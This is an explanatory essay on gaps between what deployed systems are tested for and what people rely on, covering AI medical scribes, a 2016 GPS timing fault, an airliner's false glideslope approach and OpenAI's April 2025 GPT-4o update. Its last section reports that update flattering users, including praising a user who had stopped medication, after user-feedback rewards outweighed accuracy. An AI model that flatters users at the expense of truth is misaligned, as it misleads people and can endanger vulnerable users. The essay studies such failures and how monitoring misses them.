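# Unmonitored indicators and the gap between tested and relied-upon behaviour in deployed AI systems

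## How a check can miss what people depend on

An unmonitored indicator is an output, such as a reading or signal, that people act on even though no working check would report an error in it. One example is a GPS position that is wrong while the system's own monitors report nothing. AI systems produce many more. Their developers test them before release and monitor them afterwards, but users come to depend on much that neither the tests nor the monitoring covers, such as the layout of a reply that another program has to read, or the absence of made-up facts in a medical note. When any of this breaks, it can stay broken until a user notices.

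*Relied-upon behaviour* is any output or property of a system that someone's decisions or software depend on, whether or not the developer promised it. A clinic that lets a program draft its notes relies on the program not inventing a drug allergy, even if no contract mentions allergies. An *evaluation suite* is the set of tests that a developer or deployer runs on a system, usually before release. *Monitoring* means checking the system while people are using it. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring.

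*R* is the set of behaviours people rely on, *T* is the set the evaluation suite tests, and *M* is the set that monitoring covers. The *coverage gap* is everything in *R* that is in neither *T* nor *M*, written *R* \ (*T* ∪ *M*). A long list of tests can still leave a large gap, since many of the tests may concern behaviours nobody depends on. *R* also grows without the developer doing anything, as customers build on more of the system's behaviours. A behaviour in *T* but not in *M* is checked only up to release, so the old test result won't show whether a later change has broken it.

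A *latent fault* is an existing fault that no check has reported. It may be present from the start or arise through *drift*, a change in a system's behaviour over time that nobody intended or announced. *Detection time* runs from the start of the fault until the people who can repair it recognise it, which may be long after the first user ran into it. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* relays a case from Healthwatch England, a patients' advocacy body. An AI tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had found "null demyelination", meaning none. Patients themselves were catching errors of this kind. Getting her own record corrected ends the harm to that patient, but the detection time for the product's fault keeps increasing until the vendor hears of it.

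The harm from a fault grows with the share of uses it affects multiplied by the time it takes to detect. Suppose a hospital group produces 1,000 notes a day. A fault that spoils half of them and is found within a day leaves 500 bad notes, while one that spoils 1% of them and lasts 90 days leaves 900. The rarer fault is also more likely to last, because a doctor who sees an occasional bad note has little reason to blame the software. This estimate is rough because it treats every bad note as equally harmful, and a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong date.

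### Five ways a fault escapes

A fault can go undetected in five ways, and only one of them involves a missing check. AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, provide examples of all five.

Sometimes no check exists for something people depend on. The usual accuracy test for speech recognition compares a program's transcript with a human's record of what people said. The test leaves out recordings in which nobody speaks, because they contain no words to compare, but real consultations have plenty of pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, in which the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Often it produced stock subtitle phrases or repeated acknowledgements.

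A check may also test something different from what users receive. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. They gave the scribes no patient record, whereas a hospital installation often fills in the patient's identity beforehand. The rate drops to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. Here the mismatch made the products look worse than they might in a hospital, but a mismatch can just as easily make a product look better. None of the three products showed a version number, so a buyer cannot tell whether the clinic now runs the version that was audited.

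Other checks are too coarse. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six products, found dropped words or omissions in all six and rated every product "good" or "excellent". Random variation can also make a check coarse. A check's *sensitivity* is the smallest fault that can be distinguished from random variation in its results. The 31.3% that Fox and colleagues report has a 95% confidence interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. If an update raised the true rate by three points, a second audit of the same size on fresh consultations would probably not reveal it, because two such estimates can differ by about six points by chance.

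A check can work well and still be switched off, or find problems that have little effect on the decision. The Canadian province of Ontario approved AI scribes from 20 vendors for purchase by health-care providers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) records that evaluators noticed inaccuracies in the notes of most of these vendors during procurement. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, a news report, says that in two simulated consultations, nine vendors' scribes invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Two consultations are far too few to rank vendors, but they were enough to warn of a problem. Yet the accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's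 *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

A failure is hardest to see when a check gives a correct result but measures something other than what the user needs to know. The standard score for speech transcription is a good example because its arithmetic is easy to follow by hand.

### Word error rate and the invented sentence

Word error rate, or WER, counts the edits that separate a program's transcript from a human reference transcript and divides them by the number of words spoken:

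WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of right ones), *D* the number of deletions, *I* the number of insertions and *N* the number of words in the reference. For a recording without speech, *N* is zero and the formula is undefined.

A program that transcribes a 1,000-word medical consultation with 50 small errors has a word error rate (WER) of 5%. If it also adds a sentence that nobody spoke, such as "She takes warfarin every evening and is allergic to penicillin," the ten inserted words raise the WER to 6%. If it instead writes "a" for "the" in ten more places, the ten substitutions also raise the WER to 6%. The two transcripts get the same score, although the invented sentence could lead a doctor to withhold the right antibiotic and the ten substitutions could not mislead anyone.

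Some dangerous transcription errors change only one word. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a transcript that changes "is" to "isn't", so that a patient who reported "some extra bleeding" appears to deny it. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript that changes the duration of intense pain from "two hours" to "two days", which can make an urgent case look like one that can wait.

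| Change to a 1,000-word transcript | Word errors | Rise in WER | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" for "the", ten times | 10 | 1.0 point | None |
| Invented ten-word sentence | 10 | 1.0 point | False medication and allergy |
| "isn't" for "is" | 1 | 0.1 point | Bleeding denied |
| "days" for "hours" | 1 | 0.1 point | Urgency understated |

Averaging hides the problem further. If the invented sentence appears in one consultation out of a hundred, the average WER across all of them rises by a hundredth of a point, a difference that anyone reading a product comparison would ignore.

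Word error rate (WER) is still a useful measure. It is easy to compute, anyone can reproduce it, and it gives a fair idea of how much retyping a human corrector would have to do. But it doesn't measure whether anything important in the record is false, which a doctor needs to know before acting on it.

### Invented text in Whisper, 2023

Early evidence that this happens in practice is now dated, since it concerns Whisper as it was in 2023. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The segments came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had uttered, then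 checked these by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had made up whole phrases or sentences. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or a made-up health condition. The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, so someone who checked only the word error rate (WER) could be falsely reassured.

The error rate was higher for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%), and invented text was more common with longer stretches without speech. The researchers acknowledge that the method undercounts these errors because it misses any invented text that came out the same both times.

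Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, after an update, and 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced none on the same segments, so the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. That inference is weaker than it looks because they had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, so the test could not reveal failures that the other services might have on other audio.

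### What evaluations of clinical transcription measure now

Researchers have since begun to count invented text separately. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) defined a hallucination error rate, applied it to 20 speech models and found that a low WER may hide dangerous inventions. Others test models on audio without speech, where any text is an error. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for Whisper large-v3 on its recordings and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran. The same version had scored 40.3% in the experiment described above, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on which noises the tester plays.

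Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians compare 298 patient utterances with their machine transcripts and judge whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (significant clinical impact). Word error rate (WER) tracked these labels poorly, as did every other automatic score they tried, although scores designed to compare meaning did somewhat better than those that count matching words. The sample's average WER was unusually high, at about 50%, so the finding applies more to badly garbled utterances than to typical ones. The clinicians initially agreed on only 79% of the labels. A language model that the researchers tuned to imitate the clinicians matched the final labels in 90% of cases, but the test set had only 50 cases.

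The experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to what a clinic receives because it follows errors from the audio to the finished note. They mixed background noise into 272 simulated medical interviews, transcribed the audio with Whisper large-v3 and used a second, unchanged language model to turn each transcript into a structured note. Steady noise, such as that in an office or cafeteria, raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. A note counted as unsafe if an AI judge scored it 1 or 2 out of 5 against a physician-checked reference, so the exact figures depend on the judge's accuracy. The researchers also counted flipped negations, new false warning signs and patients assigned too low an urgency category because of the noise. Under steady noise, safety errors multiplied while urgency categories stayed fairly stable, so monitoring only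 for category changes would have caught little. Background voices raised both the WER and the share of unsafe notes, so in that case monitoring the WER would have helped reveal the problem.

Auditing finished notes can catch errors that scoring the transcript cannot, since a scribe can write a false note from a perfect transcript. Fox and colleagues found that two of their three products documented a physical examination after telephone consultations, in which no examination could have taken place. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which physicians graded 356 AI-drafted notes, under 5% of the pilot's total, for wrongly included material, omissions, inventions and bias. They also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Attention to harm is still rare in the neighbouring field of medical summaries.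 *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

The reported rates of invention in that review run from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between products and tasks must account for some of the spread, but the audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that reviewers' standards may too. In the audit, Claude Opus 5 proposed candidate errors, and then it and a second AI model, GPT-5.5, each tried to refute them. In a sample of candidates, 9.3% survived under a strict instruction to refute whatever one defensibly could, and 79.0% survived under a lenient instruction with everything else unchanged. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Two clinicians who checked samples blind upheld nearly all the strict findings. They also judged the sampled important errors that the strict reviewers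 had rejected to be genuine, which suggests that the headline figure of 31.3% is too low. A hospital that compares two vendors' published error rates therefore learns little unless both vendors gave their reviewers the same instructions.

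## Two navigation faults that the monitors did not report

Satellites and airliners leave detailed records of their signals, so investigators can often reconstruct a navigation fault almost to the second. Two such faults show coverage gaps in systems with much stricter checks than an AI scribe has. In January 2016, GPS satellites broadcast a wrong time correction for half a day, and the control system raised no alarm. In July 2000, a landing aid in Samoa led an airliner down to about 400 feet, miles short of the runway, while the cockpit instruments showed a normal approach.

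### The GPS time fault of January 2016

GPS supplies time as well as position, and telephone networks use that time to synchronise their equipment. GPS time, the system's own timescale, has run continuously since January 1980. Legal time in most countries follows Coordinated Universal Time, or UTC, which occasionally gains a leap second to stay in line with the Earth's rotation. By January 2016 the two timescales differed by 17 seconds, give or take a few billionths of a second. A receiver calculates in GPS time and needs the exact difference to output UTC.

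Each satellite therefore broadcasts a few numbers that describe the difference as a straight line. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, a conference paper of September 2016, set out the conversion. In slightly simpler notation it is:

Offset = *L* + *A*₀ + *A*₁ × [(*s* − *s*₀) + 604,800 × (*W* − *W*₀)]

*L* is the number of leap seconds. *A*₀ is the small remaining difference at a reference time, and *A*₁ is the rate at which that difference changes. The square bracket gives the number of seconds since the reference time. *s* and *W* are the current second of the week and week number, *s*₀ and *W*₀ are their values at the reference time, and a week has 604,800 seconds.

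The flawed data set had an *A*₀ of −13.696 microseconds (millionths of a second), an *A*₁ of 1.243 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per second and a reference time of midnight on 11 May 2014. When 26 January 2016 began, that reference time was 625 days, or 54 million seconds, old. The error follows in two steps:

*A*₁ × 54,000,000 s = 0.671 microseconds

−13.696 + 0.671 = −13.025 microseconds

The correct value at that moment was about −0.002 microseconds. A receiver that applied the full formula was wrong by about 13.0 microseconds, and one that left out the *A*₁ term was wrong by 13.7.

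The 13-microsecond error was only in the conversion from GPS time to UTC. It did not affect positioning, because receivers calculate positions in GPS time, which was correct throughout. An error of that size in a satellite's clock would have ruined positioning, since radio waves travel almost four kilometres in 13 microseconds.

The fault came from the ground software. *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016), a talk by the head of the British timing company Chronos, reproduces a US Air Force statement that traces the fault to the removal of the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the constellation. Curry also passes on a colleague's explanation that the software took its reference week from the oldest satellite on its list and, with that satellite gone, fell back to the start of GPS time in 1980. The 1980 date and the 2014 reference time probably have the same origin, although they seem to conflict. Receiver logs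 in Curry's slides show zero for both the reference week and the reference second. The broadcast week number has only 256 possible values, so it returns to zero every 256 weeks, and it had last done so on 11 May 2014. Receivers would therefore have interpreted a date in 1980 as a date in 2014. The false *A*₀ also fits this explanation, because *A*₁ multiplied by 36 years is about 14 microseconds.

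### Eight hours until the operators knew

Satellites normally receive new data from the ground about once a day, so the fault spread with each routine upload. The table combines the broadcast times that Kovach and colleagues list with Curry's log of calls and alarms.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Satellites sending flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January, 23:26 | First satellite starts sending the flawed data | 1 |
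| 26 January, 00:21 | Chronos logs its first alarm | 5 |
| 02:00 | First call reaches Chronos's support manager | 8 |
| 07:46 | Last affected satellite starts sending the flawed data | 15 |
| 07:49 | US Air Force operators verify that users have timing problems | 15 |
| 13:11 | Correct data return on the last satellites | 0 |

The operators took about 8 hours and 20 minutes to detect the fault, longer than they took to repair it. If they had known of it when Chronos logged its first alarm, they could have kept it from reaching ten of the 15 satellites. Curry sums up the night as "No system alarms; only calls coming in from users!", and Kovach and colleagues also record that the operators did not know of the problem until outside reports arrived. The operators then stopped all uploads, found the cause and sent corrected data to all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half, at roughly eight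 times the usual rate.

The effect on users depended on what other time sources they had. One British telephone network produced nearly 2,000 alarms and other messages. A global network produced nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 pieces of its equipment had to run on their internal clocks because they had no other source. A mobile operator with backup feeds and rubidium atomic clocks reported no harm.

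### Why the accuracy standard was not breached

The US government's performance standard for civilian GPS limits the error in the UTC offset to 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for 95% of the time. A 13-microsecond error is 325 times that limit, yet it did not violate the standard.

Evaluators typically apply the standard over 30 days, or 720 hours, so the 5% allowance is 36 hours. No satellite sent the flawed data for more than 13.5 hours, or 1.9% of the period, so even a receiver that used the bad data for all of that time stayed within the allowance. Two such faults in one month would also have passed, since they would total at most 27 hours. Clocks could even have been wrong by an hour and still met the standard, because the 95% limit restricts how often errors exceed 40 nanoseconds, not how large they are.

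A separate clause in the standard covers large errors, requiring that in any hour the probability of an error beyond 120 nanoseconds without a timely alert be no more than one in 100,000. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that, for some receivers, up to 15 satellites may have exceeded this limit. But they find no violation of either clause for receivers that followed the published signal specification, because those receivers would never have used the flawed data. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means that the standard can be met while thousands of alarms are going off in telephone networks.

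### The check that some receivers made

The specification makes each data set valid for a fit interval of 144 hours, and the reference time falls about 70 hours after the interval begins. A reference time of 11 May 2014 implies an interval from 8 to 14 May 2014. A receiver that compared those dates with the current date could reject the data at once, without knowing the correct offset. A significant number of receivers did reject it, but others followed the formula without checking the dates.

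These receivers could reject the bad data and still get correct data from another satellite. Kovach and colleagues checked a one-degree grid of the Earth and found that every point always had at least one satellite in view with correct data. The specification did not explain how to choose between conflicting data sets, so they proposed a rule. A receiver would consider only data currently coming from a healthy satellite at least 5 degrees above the horizon, with a reference time within the next 72 hours, and would choose the data set with the latest reference time. When applied to that week's signals, the rule kept the error within 2 nanoseconds.

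The rule tests only the date. If the software had combined the same false *A*₀ with a current reference time, every receiver that relied on the rule would have accepted it. Comparing the offsets from different satellites could reveal such a fault, but by the morning of 26 January about half the constellation carried the flawed data, so a simple majority vote might have selected the false value.

### How a glideslope pointer can stay centred

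An instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to a runway with two radio signals from the ground. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centre line. The glideslope shows whether it is above or below the correct descent path, which usually slopes at about 3 degrees. A cockpit pointer shows the deviation from that path, and a centred pointer means the aircraft is on it.

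The glide-path signal covers a wide area, although pilots tend to imagine a narrow beam, according to *ILS System Failure* (2002), a short paper that New Zealand presented to a meeting of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation. The signal carries two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. The receiver measures how deeply each tone modulates the carrier wave and subtracts one figure from the other. The 90-hertz tone is stronger above the path, where the pointer directs the pilot down, and the 150-hertz tone is stronger below it, where the pointer directs the pilot up. If the tones measure 45% and 35%, the difference is 0.100, slightly more than the 0.091 that moves the pointer of a Boeing 767 by one dot.

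The installation at Faleolo, the airport for Apia in Samoa, created this difference with two antennas. The lower antenna sent the carrier with both tones at 40%, and this balance was the same everywhere in the sky. The upper antenna sent the tones without the carrier, with one of them reversed. Where the two signals combined, one tone became stronger and the other weaker, by an amount that depended on the angle above the ground. All the information about the aircraft's height relative to the path therefore came from the upper antenna. When its signal disappears, the difference between the tones is zero, so the pointer shows "on glideslope" wherever the aircraft is.

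The receiver had a validity check that would have removed the pointer if the signal had been too weak or if the two tones together had fallen too low. A carrier without tones would have failed that check. The lower antenna's signal passed because it was strong and its tones added up to the normal 80%. No design standard required a receiver to detect that the upper antenna's signal was missing.

### How Faleolo lost its monitor

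The ground equipment included an automatic monitor designed to detect such faults. It measured the signal's power, angle and width, among other things. If one of these went out of tolerance, the monitor had to switch to a standby transmitter or shut the glideslope down within six seconds. Pilots notice a shutdown immediately because the pointer disappears.

The official account is the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *‘Erroneous’ Glideslope Capture, Autocoupled Approach, and Go-Around* (2002), although the airline did most of the investigating. The account describes a series of failures, each of which would have been harmless by itself. One of the two glideslope transmitters had been faulty since the end of May 2000, when the amplifier for its upper antenna failed. The other worked, so the service continued without a standby. A contractor digging a ditch then cut a power and communications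 cable, which put the ILS out of service and disabled the status display in the control tower.

The airport restored the glideslope before repairing the tower display. While restoring it, the technician inadvertently left the faulty transmitter selected and the monitor in bypass, a maintenance setting that stops the monitor from shutting a transmitter down. The technician had no fully trained substitute and had taken only one long holiday in more than six years.

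A working tower display would not have revealed the mistake, because it was designed to show whether the transmitters were running, not whether someone had bypassed the monitor. A panel at the foot of the tower did show the bypass, but the controller sat upstairs. The investigators found the same weakness in both landing systems at Auckland and in at least one at Christchurch.

Pilots received a notice that the glideslope was operating "in an unmonitored status". The three pilots of Air New Zealand flight NZ60 understood this to mean that the glideslope was safe to use but that the controller could not see its status, which was what the airport meant. Neither the airport nor the pilots knew that the automatic monitor was also out of action, and the word "unmonitored" could have described either condition.

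### The descent of flight NZ60

NZ60, a Boeing 767 with 165 passengers and 11 crew, reached Faleolo on the clear, moonless night of 29 July 2000. The pilots had prepared more carefully than their procedures required. The captain briefed an alternative approach in case the ILS failed, and the third pilot listened to the system's identification signal during the approach, because they all expected the signal to stop if any part of the ILS failed. But the signal comes with the localizer, and the glideslope has none, so this extra check tested only the localizer, which was working.

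The captain had planned to meet the glideslope at 2,500 feet and 180 knots, but the autopilot captured it at 2,690 feet and 220 knots, much farther out and about 1,000 feet below the true path. All three pilots were surprised, but every instrument read normally, so they turned to the more pressing problem of slowing the aircraft. At 1,500 feet the autopilot indicated that it was ready for an automatic landing, but none of them noticed because they were still busy with the speed.

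Two of the pilots later recalled that the pointer was one or two dots high before the capture, as it would be on an ordinary approach. The flight recorder shows that the pointer was centred from the moment it appeared, and the CAA of NZ suggests that the pilots saw what they expected to see.

They finished the landing checks at about 900 feet and looked for the runway. It was not where they expected it, and each pilot found a different clue. The captain saw a distance reading that made no sense. The second pilot saw lights on a nearby island, much too high relative to the aircraft. The third pilot applied a rule of thumb from the briefing, which gives the correct altitude in feet as 300 times the distance in nautical miles from the airport's beacon, minus 500:

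At 8 miles: 300 × 8 − 500 = 1,900 feet (actual altitude about 900)

At 7 miles: 300 × 7 − 500 = 1,600 feet (actual altitude about 700)

The captain started to climb just as the other two called for it. According to the flight recorder, he disconnected the autopilot at 420 feet and the aircraft sank to 340 feet before it began to gain height. It was then about 5½ nautical miles from the runway, where a 3-degree path would have put it at roughly 1,800 feet. The aircraft had been descending at about 1,100 feet per minute, so the pilots acted with less than half a minute to spare.

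The aircraft's ground proximity warning system gave no warning. CAA of NZ estimates that it would probably have called "sink rate" at about 200 feet. The system also had a mode that warned pilots when the aircraft sank below the glideslope, but that mode used the same false signal.

On the second approach the pointer was again centred all the way down. The crew ignored it, compared their altitude with the published figure for each distance, and landed safely.

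### The user's cross-check as a defence

Nothing on the ground caught the bad parameter before the GPS uploads, whereas at Faleolo someone had switched off a suitable monitor. Users could not tell the difference, because the indicator looked healthy in both cases. Each fault came to light because someone compared the indicator with something else.

A cross-check helps only if the same fault cannot affect both sources. The distance beacon, the radio altimeter and the view from the window were independent of the glideslope transmitter. The warning mode for sinking below the glideslope depended on that transmitter. The identification signal was independent of it but carried no information about the glideslope. A telephone network that gets its time from two GPS receivers has a similar problem, since both may accept the same flawed data.

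The comparison must also be available when the user needs it. The 767's flight computer calculated its own descent path from onboard navigation and displayed the aircraft's deviation from it. When the autopilot captured the glideslope, this display disappeared from the main screen, on the assumption that the ground signal was more accurate. The figures remained on a secondary page, but no software compared them with the glideslope. CAA of NZ points out that a simple comparison of distance and altitude at that moment would have revealed a gross error.

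Even if the user compares altitude with distance promptly, a single comparison can mislead. A false path can cross the true one, and an aircraft at the crossing point will have the right altitude for its distance. The CAA of NZ concludes that detecting an erroneous glideslope with certainty takes at least two checks at different points. The GPS date check had the same limitation, because a false offset with a plausible date would have passed it.

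Test flights at Auckland showed how much the flight path depended on luck. Technicians switched off the upper antenna's signal, and an Air New Zealand 767 flew a series of approaches on the remaining signal. The pointer stayed centred while the aircraft followed very different paths, apparently steered by a tiny imbalance between the two tones. When the imbalance pointed upwards, the aircraft levelled off or climbed. With a larger imbalance pointing downwards, it descended more and more steeply, at up to 3,000 feet per minute. At Faleolo the imbalance was about 0.0016, less than a fiftieth of one dot, and the aircraft flew an average slope of about 3.5 degrees, half a degree too steep. CAA of NZ does not attribute the whole error to the imbalance. The error was too small to alert the pilots within seconds, as a steep dive or a climb would have done.

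Users also have to be willing to believe the cross-check. Pilots learn, correctly, that the ILS is usually their most accurate source, so when another source disagrees with it, they tend to suspect the other source. At Faleolo they had a further reason to suspect the other source, because separate notices described other beacons as unmonitored too. Teaching pilots to distrust the ILS would lead to more abandoned approaches and more landings with less accurate aids. CAA of NZ therefore treats the ground equipment, which airlines do not control, as the main safeguard and the pilots' checks as a last resort.

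### What changed afterwards

After the GPS fault, the US Air Force changed its operators' procedures to prevent a repeat until it could correct the software. By September 2016, Kovach and colleagues reported that the root cause had been dealt with. They called for an automatic check of each data set between its preparation and its upload, which would have closed the gap directly. They also wanted better monitoring. Work had begun on guidance for receiver manufacturers.

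The response to NZ60 mostly concerned procedures. In May 2001 ICAO asked governments to prevent the use of an ILS for normal flights while its monitor was inhibited for maintenance or testing. Notices were to state plainly that pilots must not use the aid and that it could give false indications, and controllers were to warn each approaching pilot. ICAO also recommended a status display within sight of the controller who clears the approach. New Zealand's authority reminded operators of navigation aids that its rules already required them to give controllers this information. ICAO's meeting heard that operators had apparently widely overlooked this requirement. Air New Zealand issued instructions on unmonitored aids and introduced automatic terrain-awareness calls in the cockpit.

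The receivers were not changed. Boeing replied that it knew of no reasonable way for a receiver to detect that the upper antenna's signal was missing, and ICAO doubted that a change was feasible with so many receivers in use. A newer warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and runways, offers some protection. On NZ60's flight path it would have sounded at 455 feet above the surface, just after the captain disconnected the autopilot at 478 feet. CAA of NZ also recommended that Samoa's airport authority make the tower display show when the monitor is in bypass and give technicians a checklist for leaving the equipment hut. Its report includes replies from Boeing and ICAO but none from Samoa.

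ICAO's reply mentions an earlier incident of this fault at Rio de Janeiro in February 1999, 17 months before NZ60. After a report of a similar event, Boeing had added an altitude check to the approach diagrams in its 767 manual, but it did not tell airlines why. Air New Zealand's procedures already contained such a check, and its staff did not see the amendment as urgent. The CAA of NZ asked Boeing to include the safety reason for future revisions where appropriate, and Boeing agreed to consider giving such items special attention.

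## The ChatGPT update that was not tested for flattery (April 2025)

Sycophancy in a chatbot means seeking the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic model praises weak ideas, agrees with false claims and drops correct answers when the user objects. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage this. In April 2025 the company nevertheless released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. Most pre-release checks had given good results.

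The evidence came from users. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports the exchange in a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) relays a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These reports don't show how common such replies were.

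### From training to release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025, describes how the company updates its models. Each update starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one candidate model.

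OpenAI then checks the candidate in several ways. It runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. Experts also do what staff call "vibe checks", in which they spend a long time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could get harmful help, though they also cover questions about suicide and health. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

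| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Hands-on checks | Experts' impressions | Some experts felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harmful help to malicious users | Among the best of many candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it and returned more often |
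| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

The safety result and the figures on returning users come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the rest comes from the post-mortem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that engineers had made many versions with slightly different recipes. The version known internally as HH won the A/B test, and OpenAI released it.

### How thumbs-up data may have tipped the balance

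The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. A simplified version with only two signals shows how this could happen:

Reward = *w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *U*

*P* is a reply's score on the primary signal, *U* is its score on user feedback, and *w* is the weight of the primary signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on *P* and 0.5 on *U*, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on *P* and 0.9 on *U*. These numbers are invented because the post-mortem gives no weights.

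| *w* | Reward for the honest reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The ranking reverses when *w* falls below two thirds. If *w* starts at 0.8, a change that lowers it by 0.1 leaves the ranking unchanged, but two such changes together make flattery the better-rewarded reply. Testing each change separately cannot reveal this fault. This would fit OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have caused the damage.

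The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message is a standing instruction the model receives before a conversation, so a bad one can change the model's manner without retraining. OpenAI also wrote in its post-mortem that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

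Research on open models, whose intermediate versions anyone can test, also suggests that user feedback is not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest single increase. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions from five model families. Every base model (a model before any fine-tuning) already deferred to claims in the prompt. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. These findings do not rule out OpenAI's account of the April increase, because training that rewards sycophancy can increase it in a model that is already sycophantic.

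### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

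The fault was detected about three days after the release began, but it probably started earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. By Altman's account, detection took about a month, and the rollback removed only the latest increase in sycophancy.

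An early sign came in March, when Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how much harm any particular update caused.

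OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only imperfectly and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. In its first statement, it had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

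### A missing test or an overruled warning

One explanation is that nobody measured flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Suitable tests existed outside the company. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of tests.

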